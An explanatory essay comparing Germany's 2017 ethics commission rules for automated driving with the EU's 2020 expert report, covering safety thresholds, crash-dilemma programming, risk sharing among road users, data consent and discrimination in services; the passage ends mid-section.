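# Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving compared with the EU's 2020 expert report

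## The two documents and the safety standard each sets

Automated vehicles have systems that do some or all of the driving. Their makers must decide in advance some things that a human driver decides on the spot, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, and governments must decide how safe these vehicles must be before they are allowed on public roads. Two expert bodies in Europe have written ethical guidance on these questions. In June 2017, a German ethics commission published 20 rules (the German rules, Rule 1 to Rule 20) in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report of the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure (BMVI in German). In September 2020, an independent group of experts working for the European Commission published 20 recommendations (the EU report, Recommendation 1 to Recommendation 20) in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*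 (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, 2020).

Neither document is law. The German commission advised a minister, and the EU report carries a notice that its views do not necessarily reflect those of the European Commission.

### Authors and mandates

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the German commission in July 2016, and it first met that September. Its task was to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". Christoph Luetge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, wrote in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that hardly any country had produced a broad ethics code of this kind before regulating.

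Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other 13 members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the chairman of the national consumer federation, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and the president of acatech, the German academy of engineering. Most of the rest were professors of law, philosophy or technology assessment. The members split into five working groups, held five plenary meetings, took test drives and questioned outside experts, including the carmakers' association and the federal data protection office. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the result in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's notice *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017).

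The EU group also had 14 members, but they served as individuals. Parlementaire Monitor's *Horizon 2020 Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (2019), a copy of the group's entry in the Commission's register, describes an informal, temporary body under the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation, with members drawn from a database of experts. According to the entry, the group was to address ethical concerns because public acceptance of the technology depended on them.

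Jean-François Bonnefon, the chair, is a psychologist known for the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. TU Delft's *Filippo Santoni de Sio member of EU expert group on ethics* (2019) introduced him as a social scientist from MIT, but his post there was a visiting one. His curriculum vitae (Bonnefon, 2023) gives his position as research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, at the Toulouse School of Economics. The rapporteur, responsible for drafting the text, was Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology. *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021) lists the other twelve members as three moral philosophers, two lawyers, a data scientist, a traffic psychologist, a social scientist and four transport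 engineers.

The group held six formal meetings between June 2019 and June 2020, including a workshop where industry, associations and officials could propose changes to a draft. In Germany, by contrast, leaders of interested organisations sat on the commission itself, so the agreed rules were already partly a settlement among those organisations.

### From Berlin to Brussels

In September 2017, three months after the German rules appeared, EU transport ministers met the Commission and industry in Frankfurt. The meeting led to the Ethics Task Force, an initiative of member states, which reported in 2018 and recommended discussing the ethics of automated vehicles at European level. The Commission responded in May 2018 with its strategy paper on driverless transport, *On the road to automated mobility*. In it, the Commission promised a "dedicated Forum" as a follow-up to the task force, and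 this promise led to the expert group.

Bonnefon and his co-authors list the German rules among seven key documents, alongside the Ethics Task Force's report and the EU's general data protection law. They say the EU report "acknowledges existing principles and recommendations" and takes up questions that earlier groups had left open. They also say its recommendations on sharing risk among road users "go beyond the guidelines of the German Ethics Commission". They describe its work on dilemmas, situations in which the vehicle can no longer avoid harm and its behaviour determines who suffers it, as "a continuation" of the German work that adds positive advice to the German prohibitions. They changed the general safety threshold as well, but do not claim that this is an advance on the German rules.

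### Foundations

The German commission's Rule 1 makes safety for all road users the primary purpose of automated transport. It also places technological development under "the principle of personal autonomy", meaning that people are free to act and are responsible for what they do. The commission argued that autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively than one should, and concluded that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom".

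Autonomy rests on Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. The commission used the clause to limit what engineers may program. It also told lawmakers to respect the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because doing so reduces them to instruments. The commission acknowledged in the BMVI report that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position.

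The EU group took eight principles from the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights:

- non-maleficence (do no harm)
- beneficence (do good)
- dignity
- personal autonomy
- responsibility
- justice
- solidarity
- inclusive deliberation

The EU report shares the principles of dignity and autonomy with the German rules. The two documents differ most on justice, which the EU expert group took to require evening out exposure to harm between categories of road user. Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022) note in *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the EU report's first six principles are standard in AI ethics, while solidarity and inclusive deliberation are less common.

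The group did not argue for its eight principles. Santoni de Sio defends this against the objection that people disagree about values. He argues that Europe has already adopted these principles, so they give designers an uncontroversial place to start. This answers only part of the objection, because people who accept all eight may still rank them differently when they conflict. The group itself conceded that nobody can apply them by "a mechanical top-down procedure".

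The 2020 report handles such conflicts through Responsible Research and Innovation, an approach to technology policy in which developers, regulators, users and the wider public work out together, early in the design process, what shared values require of a technology. The alternative is to build first and adapt later, when changes cost more. The expert group contrasted its approach with what it called the "solutionist" story, in which introducing driverless vehicles is enough to cut deaths and emissions. The group thought those benefits were possible, but only if people designed and regulated for them.

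### Form and scope

The German rules fill about four pages. Most are general, and many do not specify who should carry them out. Each recommendation in the EU report assigns tasks to manufacturers and deployers, policymakers, and researchers, and a closing table lists suggested first steps for each group. For Recommendation 1, manufacturers should state in the short term which benchmark they compare their vehicles with, policymakers should later set standard benchmarks, and researchers should develop better measurement methods. These recommendations are more usable than a bare rule but less precise than an engineering specification. Fossa and colleagues, a team of philosophers and engineers in Milan, found them ambiguous enough to propose flowcharts and checklists for applying them.

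The documents also consider different kinds of vehicles. Engineers grade automation on a Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which the European Commission summarised in its strategy paper roughly as follows:

| Level | The system | The human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Does none of the driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed in certain situations | Watches the road throughout |
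| 3 | Drives in certain situations and recognises its limits | Takes over on request, with enough warning |
| 4 | Copes with everything within a defined use, such as motorway driving or a fixed shuttle route | Has no driving task within that use |
| 5 | Copes with everything for the whole journey | Need not be a driver at all |

The German commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5, although several of its rules deal with the transfer of control to a driver and so also apply to Level 3. The EU group covered every level from 1 upwards, reasoning that partly automated cars, already on sale, may cause serious safety problems more often than the rare dilemmas that had dominated public debate.

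### How safe is safe enough?

Germany's Rule 2 allows automated driving to be licensed only if it can be expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Under Rule 3, if the balance is positive, accidents that technology cannot yet prevent are not a reason to keep the vehicles off the road.

Recommendation 1 of the EU report requires that automated vehicles decrease physical harm, "or at least do not increase" it, compared with a properly calculated benchmark for conventional driving. This minimum is slightly lower than that of Germany's Rule 2, which a vehicle exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would fail. But the EU group added three conditions that make its standard harder to meet than Germany's in most realistic cases.

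Recommendation 1 of the EU report protects each category of road user. If human drivers in a town injured 60 car occupants and 40 cyclists a year, and automated vehicles travelling the same distances injured 30 occupants and 45 cyclists, total injuries would fall from 100 to 75. The balance of risks would be positive, but the vehicles would fail Recommendation 1 because cyclists would be worse off. Germany's Rule 2 contains no such test. The German commission came closest to one in its commentary on crash programming, where it said that software to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it lowered the risk to every road user equally.

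Second, every new model must pass on its own, so a manufacturer cannot offset a dangerous model with a safe one, and a vehicle must pass again after every software update. Rule 2 refers only to licensing "automated systems" and does not specify whether each model and update must pass separately, although Rule 11 requires manufacturers to keep observing and improving what they have sold.

Under the last condition, benefits such as cleaner air or shorter traffic jams cannot make up for added injuries. The EU group mostly spelled out what the German rules had implied, since their Rule 2 already puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations".

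It is difficult to check whether automated vehicles meet either standard. The obvious measure is deaths and injuries per million kilometres, but Bonnefon and colleagues explained in 2020 that it might take decades to yield firm conclusions, because serious crashes are rare and there were few automated vehicles on the road. Many crashes go unregistered, and existing records often lack detail, sometimes even on whether the automation was switched on. Comparing injury rates for automated and conventional cars can also mislead. Drivers used partial automation mainly on motorways, where crashes are infrequent anyway, and companies may test in good weather. New automated cars also tend to have modern safety equipment that older cars lack, so a lower injury rate may have nothing to do with the automation.

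Because road deaths are rare, it takes a great deal of driving to compare a new model's death rate with that of human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 200 million kilometres. A new model that was exactly as dangerous would have a probability of about *e*^(−*D*/200 million) of covering *D* kilometres without a death, which drops below 5 per cent only when *D* reaches about 600 million. A manufacturer would therefore need about 600 million death-free kilometres to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model is as deadly as a human driver. If every update must pass separately, the software may well change before the test is complete. Larger fleets shorten the wait, but they don't remove the differences in roads and weather. The group therefore wanted continuous monitoring that also counts near-collisions and tests single functions, such as recognising traffic lights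 or keeping in lane.

In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, welcomed the research but said the experts should have taken a stronger stance on the baseline. It wanted the EU to aim for vehicles at least as good as most safe drivers on today's roads. An average for human driving includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a vehicle that only just beats it may drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The International Telecommunication Union's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), to which EU group member Nick Reed contributed, raises a similar doubt. It interprets Recommendation 1 as requiring performance "at least a little better than an average driver" and questions whether society will accept that, particularly if automation brings new kinds of collision.

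The same criticism applies to Rule 2, as the German commission knew. In its report, the commission asks how much safer than humans a system must be before society accepts it, but gives no figure. There is a case for the lower standard, because if vehicles only slightly better than the average driver would already save lives, delaying them until they match the best drivers means more deaths in the meantime. Rule 6 gives this argument some support, since it says that introducing automation may be ethically required where it can reduce harm.

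### Matters that only one document covers

- **Compulsory automation (Rule 6).** The German commission called a legal duty to use fully automated vehicles ethically questionable if it makes people submit to technological imperatives. A general gain in safety could not justify it alone, and the commission counted even the enjoyment of driving among the freedoms at stake.
- **Central traffic control (Rule 13).** Connecting all motor vehicles and steering them centrally, as in rail or air transport, is questionable unless the system can safely rule out total surveillance and manipulation.
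- **Open-road testing (Recommendation 3).** The EU group wanted a European framework setting out which simulations and track tests must come first, who certifies a vehicle as ready, and how companies protect road users who do not know that a test is under way. An Uber test vehicle had killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018; according to the ITU report, its safety driver noticed her only when the collision was unavoidable.
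- **Justified breaches of traffic rules (Recommendation 4).** A vehicle may need to mount a kerb to let an ambulance through. Lawmakers could change the rule, have the vehicle hand the decision to a human with enough time and information to take it, or let the vehicle break the rule if it can explain why, leaving courts to judge afterwards. Comfort and efficiency never justify a breach.

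## Unavoidable crashes and the equal treatment of road users

### The German rules on dilemmas

The German rules on crashes begin with prevention. In Rule 5, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) asked engineers to design vehicles so that dilemmas do not arise. The means it listed were keeping vehicles to traffic they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, signalling to people at risk, and building "intelligent" road infrastructure. It also said vehicles should drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users".

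If a crash is unavoidable, Rule 7 gives human life priority. The software must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. When no person is in danger, the commission ranked protecting highly developed animals above preventing simple property damage, because animals can suffer.

The commission knew that ranking people above property can go wrong. If a car spares a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker or an electricity substation, the resulting oil spill or city-wide power failure could injure more people than the manoeuvre saved. To minimise injuries consistently, the software would have to estimate these effects, which was not feasible in 2017. The commission kept the simple ranking because engineers could build it and it was expected to reduce accidents the most in most cases.

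Rule 8 deals with choices between one human life and another. The commission thought these choices could not be standardised or programmed in an "ethically unquestionable" way, because they depend on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. It also relied on German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Courts judge culpability afterwards, in light of the special circumstances, and the commission thought such judgements could not easily be turned into instructions written in advance. It suggested that an independent public agency collect the lessons of such crashes.

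The German commission also worried that someone else would decide whether a car's occupant dies, a problem better sensors would not remove. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing. A human driver can go over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a self-learning system makes that choice. The commission thought this undermined autonomy even if most people would agree with the choice. But the argument only works for the occupant, because the children's lives depend on someone else's decision whoever is driving.

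Rule 9 then sets limits on crash software:

- It must not distinguish between people by personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution).
- It must not offset victims, meaning sacrifice some people to save others.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

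The commission added that car users have no duty to give up their own lives for others. In the hillside case, this is hard to reconcile with the protection of uninvolved people, unless driving on does not count as sacrificing the children.

### Why software may reduce the number of injuries

Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but may allow software that reduces the number of victims. To reconcile these positions, the commission had to address the Aviation Security Act judgment. That case concerned a power to shoot down a hijacked airliner to protect people on the ground, and the judgment prohibited using innocent people as instruments.

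The commission argued that crash software can be different:

1. When engineers write the software, nobody knows whom it will harm. It works with probabilities, whereas the passengers on a hijacked airliner are already identifiable.
2. Suppose the software lowers the risk to every single road user in equal measure.
3. It is then in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people who later become its victims.
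4. Software that served those people's own interests does not treat them as mere instruments, so it does not violate the constitution's guarantee of human dignity.

The German commission compared harm-minimizing software to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. On this basis, it allowed software to be programmed to choose property damage over injury, injury over death, and fewer victims over more. The commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed any killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong.

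In some crashes, several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable in these cases, but the German commission's members could not agree and called for further study.

The second step is the weak point because software that minimises the number of victims will favour a full car over a lone cyclist every time it must choose between them. People who mostly cycle alone therefore gain less from it than families who travel by car, and some could end up worse off. The argument supports such software only if somebody has checked how its benefits are distributed among different road users. The commission did not explain how to check this, or whether "equal measure" means the same percentage reduction or the same absolute reduction.

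### The EU report's answer to dilemmas

Bonnefon and colleagues also doubted that anyone could regulate a vehicle's exact behaviour in a dilemma. They thought it might be ethically and legally impermissible to let a vehicle actively choose to hit a specific person, and they noted that the vehicle's predictions of each manoeuvre's outcome may be very uncertain. They added that a vehicle manages risk continuously, so it is hard to say when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma. They concluded that a dilemma is "a limit case of risk management".

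Recommendation 6 therefore prescribes no outcome. It accepts the vehicle's behaviour by default if three conditions hold:

- Throughout the sequence leading to the crash, the vehicle complied with the major ethical and legal principles in the EU report.
- It also complied with the principles of risk management that follow from Recommendation 5.
- No reasonable and practicable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

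These conditions concern how the car drove before the emergency more than what it did in the last second. A car might pass a row of parked vans at 50 km/h and hit a pedestrian who steps out. If slowing to 30 km/h would have been reasonable and would have prevented the dilemma, the car fails the last condition, whatever it did at the end. In this respect, the EU group turned German Rule 5 into a test that investigators can apply after a crash.

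The group hoped that default acceptance would give manufacturers the confidence to deploy their vehicles. But engineers still have to write software for the last second before a crash, and Recommendation 6 does not specify how the software should choose between two collisions when all three conditions hold. The EU report contains no separate ban on offsetting victims, although its principle of dignity rules out sacrificing fundamental rights for other social goods. It follows the German commission on personal features and credits earlier groups with reinforcing the ban on using age and gender in crash software. Santoni de Sio later interpreted the dignity principle to mean that collision software must not discriminate against any person or group by design, explicitly or implicitly.

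### Sharing risk in everyday driving

Recommendation 5 goes furthest beyond the German rules. It is based on the harm-to-exposure ratio, which is the harm a category of road user suffers relative to the time it spends on the road. If cyclists have a high ratio and cars are involved in many of their deaths, policymakers may require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce the danger to cyclists. Vehicles could slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if this leaves less space for other road users.

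The EU group accepted such measures only if the vehicle can reliably detect the people concerned, the evidence shows that their ratio is high, and the total harm to any other category does not rise above its current level. It also wanted public debate before anyone adopted them.

Santoni de Sio discusses both recommendations under the heading of road justice. He stresses that vulnerable road users should get the same level of safety as everyone else, not a higher one, and that vehicles must treat them differently to achieve this. He also lists as an open philosophical question why it is wrong for some groups to bear more risk than others. The EU report doesn't answer this question, which matters whenever distributing risk more equally would reduce total safety.

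In a hypothetical example, cyclists account for 10 per cent of the hours people spend on the road and 20 deaths a year, while car occupants account for 90 per cent of the hours and 80 deaths. Under Policy A, automated vehicles are programmed so that deaths in both groups fall by a fifth. Under Policy B, they are programmed mainly to protect cyclists.

| | Cyclists killed | Car occupants killed | Total killed | Cyclist deaths per 1% of road hours | Occupant deaths per 1% of road hours |
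| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 20 | 80 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| Policy A | 16 | 64 | 80 | 1.60 | 0.71 |
| Policy B | 10 | 76 | 86 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Under Policy A, an hour on the road remains 2.25 times as deadly for a cyclist as for a car occupant. Policy B reduces this ratio to about 1.2. Policy A fits the German condition that risk should fall for everyone in equal measure, if that means by the same percentage. Policy B fits Recommendation 5, but it leads to six more deaths than Policy A, with six fewer cyclists but twelve more car occupants killed.

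The EU report does not say which policy to prefer. Under its limit on harm to other groups, car occupants' deaths are compared with the current 80, so the twelve lives that Policy A would have saved do not count against Policy B. The German rules do not clearly forbid Policy B either, because it lowers total harm and so meets their requirement of a positive balance of risks, but the German commission's equal-risk argument does not support the policy.

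Supporters of Policy B can reply that cyclists have a stronger claim to protection because they endanger other people far less than cars do. That might justify accepting more deaths overall, but it cannot justify narrowing the gap for its own sake. A third policy in which 16 cyclists and 76 car occupants died would be more equal than Policy A without saving any more cyclists. The text of Recommendation 5 does not exclude this policy. A better rule would count a narrower gap as progress only when it comes from making the more endangered group safer.

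Some everyday conflicts involve time more than injury. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts about an automated car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Its passenger was heading to an important meeting, and the opposite lane was empty, but double yellow lines prohibited overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. The researchers criticised the EU group's advice on dilemmas for assuming that a crash is unavoidable and not fully covering such routine conflicts. The criticism is fair for Recommendation 6 but less so for Recommendation 5, which is about ordinary driving, although a harm-to-exposure ratio cannot determine how long a passenger should wait.

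### Extra caution around children and wheelchair users

The EU group also suggested that vehicles might slow down and leave more room for young children, because their movements are less predictable, and for wheelchair users, visually impaired people and large groups of pedestrians. Germany's Rule 9 forbids vehicles from using personal features, including age and physical constitution.

Slowing down outside a school does not directly conflict with Rule 9, which applies only to unavoidable accidents. The car slows down to avoid an accident, as it should under Rule 5. Its software treats a person's age as evidence that they may run into the road, without ranking a child's life above an adult's.

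In practice, it is harder to separate using age to prevent a crash from using it to choose who is hit. If a car moves half a metre to the right to give a child on the left more room, then skids on ice and hits an adult on the right, the child's age has helped determine who was hit, even though nobody programmed the car to choose the adult. Engineers could let the software use age to predict movement but not to choose between collisions. They would still need to define the point at which an accident becomes unavoidable, which the EU group itself considered hard to identify. Recommendation 5 and Rule 9 are therefore compatible in principle, but a manufacturer that follows both has to define that point itself.

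### How people and software distribute risk

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) tested how people in Germany would share out such risks. A representative sample of 1,807 people were shown a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and moved the car left or right with a slider. The middle position minimised the total probability of a crash. Participants were to assume that any crash would kill everyone involved.

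On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers and towards the one with fewer, even though this made a crash more likely overall. The results were much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, so they accepted some extra danger to themselves to benefit others. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92 per cent correctly said that the middle position was safest for the car, which suggests that the result was not due to misunderstanding.

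Participants gave a cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one occupant, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. As the number of people in the other car increased, participants moved closer to the cyclist. This is some evidence that Germans accept weighing the number of people at risk in everyday driving, which can work against the equality that Recommendation 5 is meant to promote. The survey provides little evidence of how much extra room people would give cyclists for being easier to injure, because every crash in it was equally deadly.

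Engineers have also tried to program a fair distribution of risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that generates many possible paths for the vehicle and calculates the risk each one creates for every road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle body protects the person, but no personal characteristics. The software avoids paths above a maximum acceptable risk if it can, then scores the rest. Leaving aside comfort and travel time, the core of the score is:

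cost = *a* × average risk + *b* × average difference in risk between road users + *c* × worst possible harm

The software takes the path with the lowest cost, so the ethical judgement lies in choosing the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to 4 units of risk and a car occupant to 1, while another exposes each of them to 3. The first path has the lower average risk (2.5 against 3), but the second divides the risk equally. If the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the software takes the equal path once *b* exceeds a sixth of *a*. Choosing between policies A and B involves the same trade-off for a whole country. The researchers left the weights for society to decide and used equal weights in their tests.

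Researchers compared the ethical algorithm in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish version, which protected only its own vehicle, and a standard version, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical version left its own vehicle about as safe as the selfish one did and substantially lowered the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced more risk than the automated vehicle. In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish versions. There were few crashes, and the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle, so the test is better evidence that engineers can program risk sharing than of how many injuries it would prevent.

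### Personal characteristics in German and EU law

Germany passed its Act on Autonomous Driving in July 2021. The government's bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*) aimed to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) quotes the Act's provisions on crashes. Vehicles need an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If danger to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people differently because of personal characteristics.

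The Act's clause follows Rule 9 but is less specific, because it does not define personal characteristics. Kriebitz and his co-authors, who include the former commission member Luetge, ask whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic. The answer matters for the algorithm by Geisslinger and colleagues, which includes an option to give less weight to the risk to road users who caused the danger, such as a pedestrian who crosses illegally. They left this option out of their simulations, and the Act does not make clear whether a manufacturer could use it.

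Kriebitz and colleagues also wanted a clear statement on whether software may consider the number of potential victims. They thought the Act probably follows the commission and the Constitutional Court in rejecting the offsetting of lives. They believed the public sector, not companies, should settle the matter.

EU law has a similar ban. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated driving systems for certain uses, requires that the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it. This protects more people than the last part of Rule 9 because it also covers drivers of other cars, who are themselves involved in creating traffic risk.

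Under the next provision, manufacturers "should" take road users' vulnerability into account in crash avoidance and mitigation. The regulation doesn't define "vulnerability" or "personal characteristic", so a wheelchair user's disability could count as either. The two provisions are consistent if vulnerability means how exposed someone is to injury and the ban concerns how much their life is valued.

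The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 without changing the provisions on personal characteristics. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a vehicle parks itself. These vehicles may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users who cut in, cross or stand in their path. At parking speeds, lawmakers could require the prevention that Rule 5 calls for, without allowing for dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable.

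## Data, discrimination in services and explainable decisions

An automated vehicle avoids collisions by constantly recording what is around it, and it can also record the people inside. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that companies could use cabin sensors, video and facial recognition to identify passengers and build profiles of them over time. Both expert bodies therefore asked who should control this information and what people should be able to find out about how companies use the data.

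### Consent and its limits

Rule 15 of the German rules gives vehicle keepers and users data sovereignty, meaning that they decide whether anyone may pass on and use their vehicle's data. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle, usually its owner. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered this decision voluntary only if people have serious and practicable alternatives. It wanted action before companies' access to vehicle data became an established fact, as had happened with search engines and social networks.

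The commission also proposed privacy-friendly factory settings, under which a new vehicle would not collect or process data irrelevant to safety until the driver switched this on. It suggested that parliament could pass a statute authorising the processing of data needed to control the vehicle. Parliament could even allow automated driving only if the vehicle exchanged data about its condition with other vehicles and the road infrastructure, with identities replaced by codes. Data sovereignty therefore limits businesses' use of data but does not let a keeper stop a vehicle from sharing the data it needs to drive safely.

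Recommendation 7 of the EU report closely follows Germany's Rule 15. Manufacturers and service providers must tell people why they collect data, and they need explicit consent for any purpose not required for the vehicle to function, such as advertising. If someone refuses, the company must explain the consequences but may not deny them the service. This gives the German demand for "serious alternatives" a definite meaning, because a driverless taxi company could not turn away passengers who refuse targeted advertising.

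It does not settle what happens if the company charges €10 for a ride with data sharing and €20 without. Nobody is denied a ride, but a passenger with little money may not feel free to refuse data sharing. The German commission thought "pay as you drive" insurance could similarly restrict people's freedom even though it appears voluntary.

Under Recommendation 8, unlike the German rules, consent alone may not be enough to protect people. Someone who needs a ride late at night in an unsafe area will accept almost any terms. People also cannot foresee what a company will infer from the data they agree to share. The EU group noted that software could infer financial status, ethnicity, political views and personal associations. It therefore wanted industry standards on which inferences are reasonable. Inferring someone's race or age to decide what to offer them would be unacceptable. The group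 also suggested software that lets people set a general policy for their data, and competition rules to stop a single provider from controlling an area.

The German commission had recognised part of this problem when it said the state must protect drivers who can no longer tell how their data are used. But it stressed that people should also be free to disclose their data. A standard that bans an inference even for people who would welcome it restricts that freedom. The best argument for such a standard is that one person's consent can affect others. If enough passengers share their data, a company can estimate the characteristics of people who have shared nothing.

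### A passer-by filmed by a robotaxi

Suppose a robotaxi films a woman entering an addiction clinic. Rule 15 gives her no say over the recording because she is neither the vehicle's keeper nor its user. The German commission noticed this gap and wrote that any consent required from passers-by would need "legally compliant approaches", but it did not propose any.

In Recommendation 9, the EU group asked lawmakers to decide who has rights over data that concern several people at once. The woman, the passenger and the robotaxi company may all have claims to the same footage, and an insurer may want it too. The group also wanted to protect people from inferences drawn from anonymised data. Even if the company removes every face and name, its records might show that most people who get out at this address on Tuesday mornings are patients. An insurer could then draw conclusions about anyone who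 gets out there at that time. The group pointed out that data protection law did not cover anonymised data, although such data can reveal disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

Recommendation 10 would at least let the woman know about the filming. It suggests street signs, flashing icons, sounds or alerts on wearable devices when people enter or leave an area where vehicles collect intrusive data. These notices would also explain people's rights, such as having their data deleted, and point out other routes.

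A sign warning of cameras does little for a pedestrian visiting a clinic with only one entrance. Expecting her to take another route also fits poorly with Recommendation 5, which says vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users, not the other way round. If she asks the company to delete her footage, it might have to process more data about her to identify her in it. The EU group acknowledged that people need less warning when companies limit themselves more strictly to necessary data. Blurring her face on board the vehicle and quickly deleting unneeded data would protect her better than a sign.

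### Sharing safety data

Manufacturers can learn from some of each other's recordings, especially those of a vehicle's mistakes. Under Rule 18, they should submit relevant scenarios to a central catalogue at a neutral body, which the German commission wanted to be an independent public institution like the accident agency it proposed in Rule 8. The commission had in mind cases in which a vehicle misread its surroundings and the automated mode switched off. For example, if one make of car mistook a cyclist carrying a ladder for a signpost, the body could turn the case into a test for every make.

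Rule 18 also covers self-learning systems, which keep changing while the vehicle is in use. The commission would allow them only if they made driving safer and met the safety requirements. Given the technology of 2017, it wanted to keep them out of safety-critical functions. Each vehicle would learn different things, so a test of one vehicle would become a less and less reliable guide to how the others behave.

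In Recommendation 13, which is broader, the EU group wanted policymakers to identify high-value datasets, such as maps and data on weather, traffic patterns, crashes and near-crashes, and keep them free and open. The group compared these datasets to infrastructure that everyone needs. Open data would let independent investigators study crashes and help small companies compete with manufacturers that have large fleets. Policymakers would standardise the formats and decide which public and private organisations had to contribute.

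Opening up crash data is hard to reconcile with the EU group's warning about anonymous data. A record of when and where a crash happened may identify the injured person to anyone who reads the local newspaper. A neutral body could keep the detailed recordings confidential and publish only test scenarios, although outsiders would have to trust its selection. The EU group required compliance with data protection law and accepted that manufacturers might sometimes share information extracted from recordings instead of the recordings themselves. The German model is safer for crash data, but there is little reason not to publish maps and weather data, which identify nobody.

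Large stores of data and connected vehicles also attract attackers. Under Rule 14, automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks and system weaknesses would not do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". This test is unusual because it depends on public confidence as well as injuries. Under Recommendation 7, manufacturers should protect their systems against manipulation and unauthorised access, but this is not a condition for automated driving.

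### Discrimination outside crashes

Germany's Rule 9 bans the use of personal features, but only in unavoidable accidents. No other German rule extends the ban to fares, waiting times or service areas, although the commission hoped driverless vehicles would help people with reduced mobility take part in society.

Recommendation 11 of the EU report addresses discrimination in services. A company might refuse some customers, move them down the queue at busy times or charge them more. The EU group objected to worse treatment connected, directly or indirectly, with characteristics such as race, gender, religion, income or place of residence, but not to cheaper fares for vulnerable groups or discounts for frequent users. EU law already prohibits some of this discrimination. The group also wanted companies to help reduce existing inequalities and suggested that governments use subsidies, taxes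 and fines to encourage them.

Indirect discrimination is hard to detect. Software trained on past damage to vehicles might learn to avoid teenagers or the residents of certain districts, even if no one programmed it to. Recommendation 12 therefore calls for independent bodies, including representatives of consumers or users, to audit the algorithms.

An auditor could send a robotaxi company 1,000 ride requests from each of two districts, at the same times and for trips of the same length. If the company refused 40 requests from one district and 190 from the other, it would have to explain the difference. The gap alone would not prove discrimination, because the second district might have roads that the vehicles cannot handle. The auditor would need the company's records to find out whether that was the reason.

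Audits also need to cover what vehicles detect. The EU group warned that biased training data could disadvantage women, children and people with darker skin, and that errors in recognising objects could be dangerous. If a vehicle overlooks children more often than adults, it puts them in more danger even though its software never ranks their lives. Rule 9 does not clearly cover this, because the unequal treatment happens before any crash becomes unavoidable.

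### Choosing which mistakes a camera makes

Even unbiased recognition software makes mistakes, and its developers have to decide which mistakes are worse. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) examines this choice and what the German rules and the EU report imply for it.

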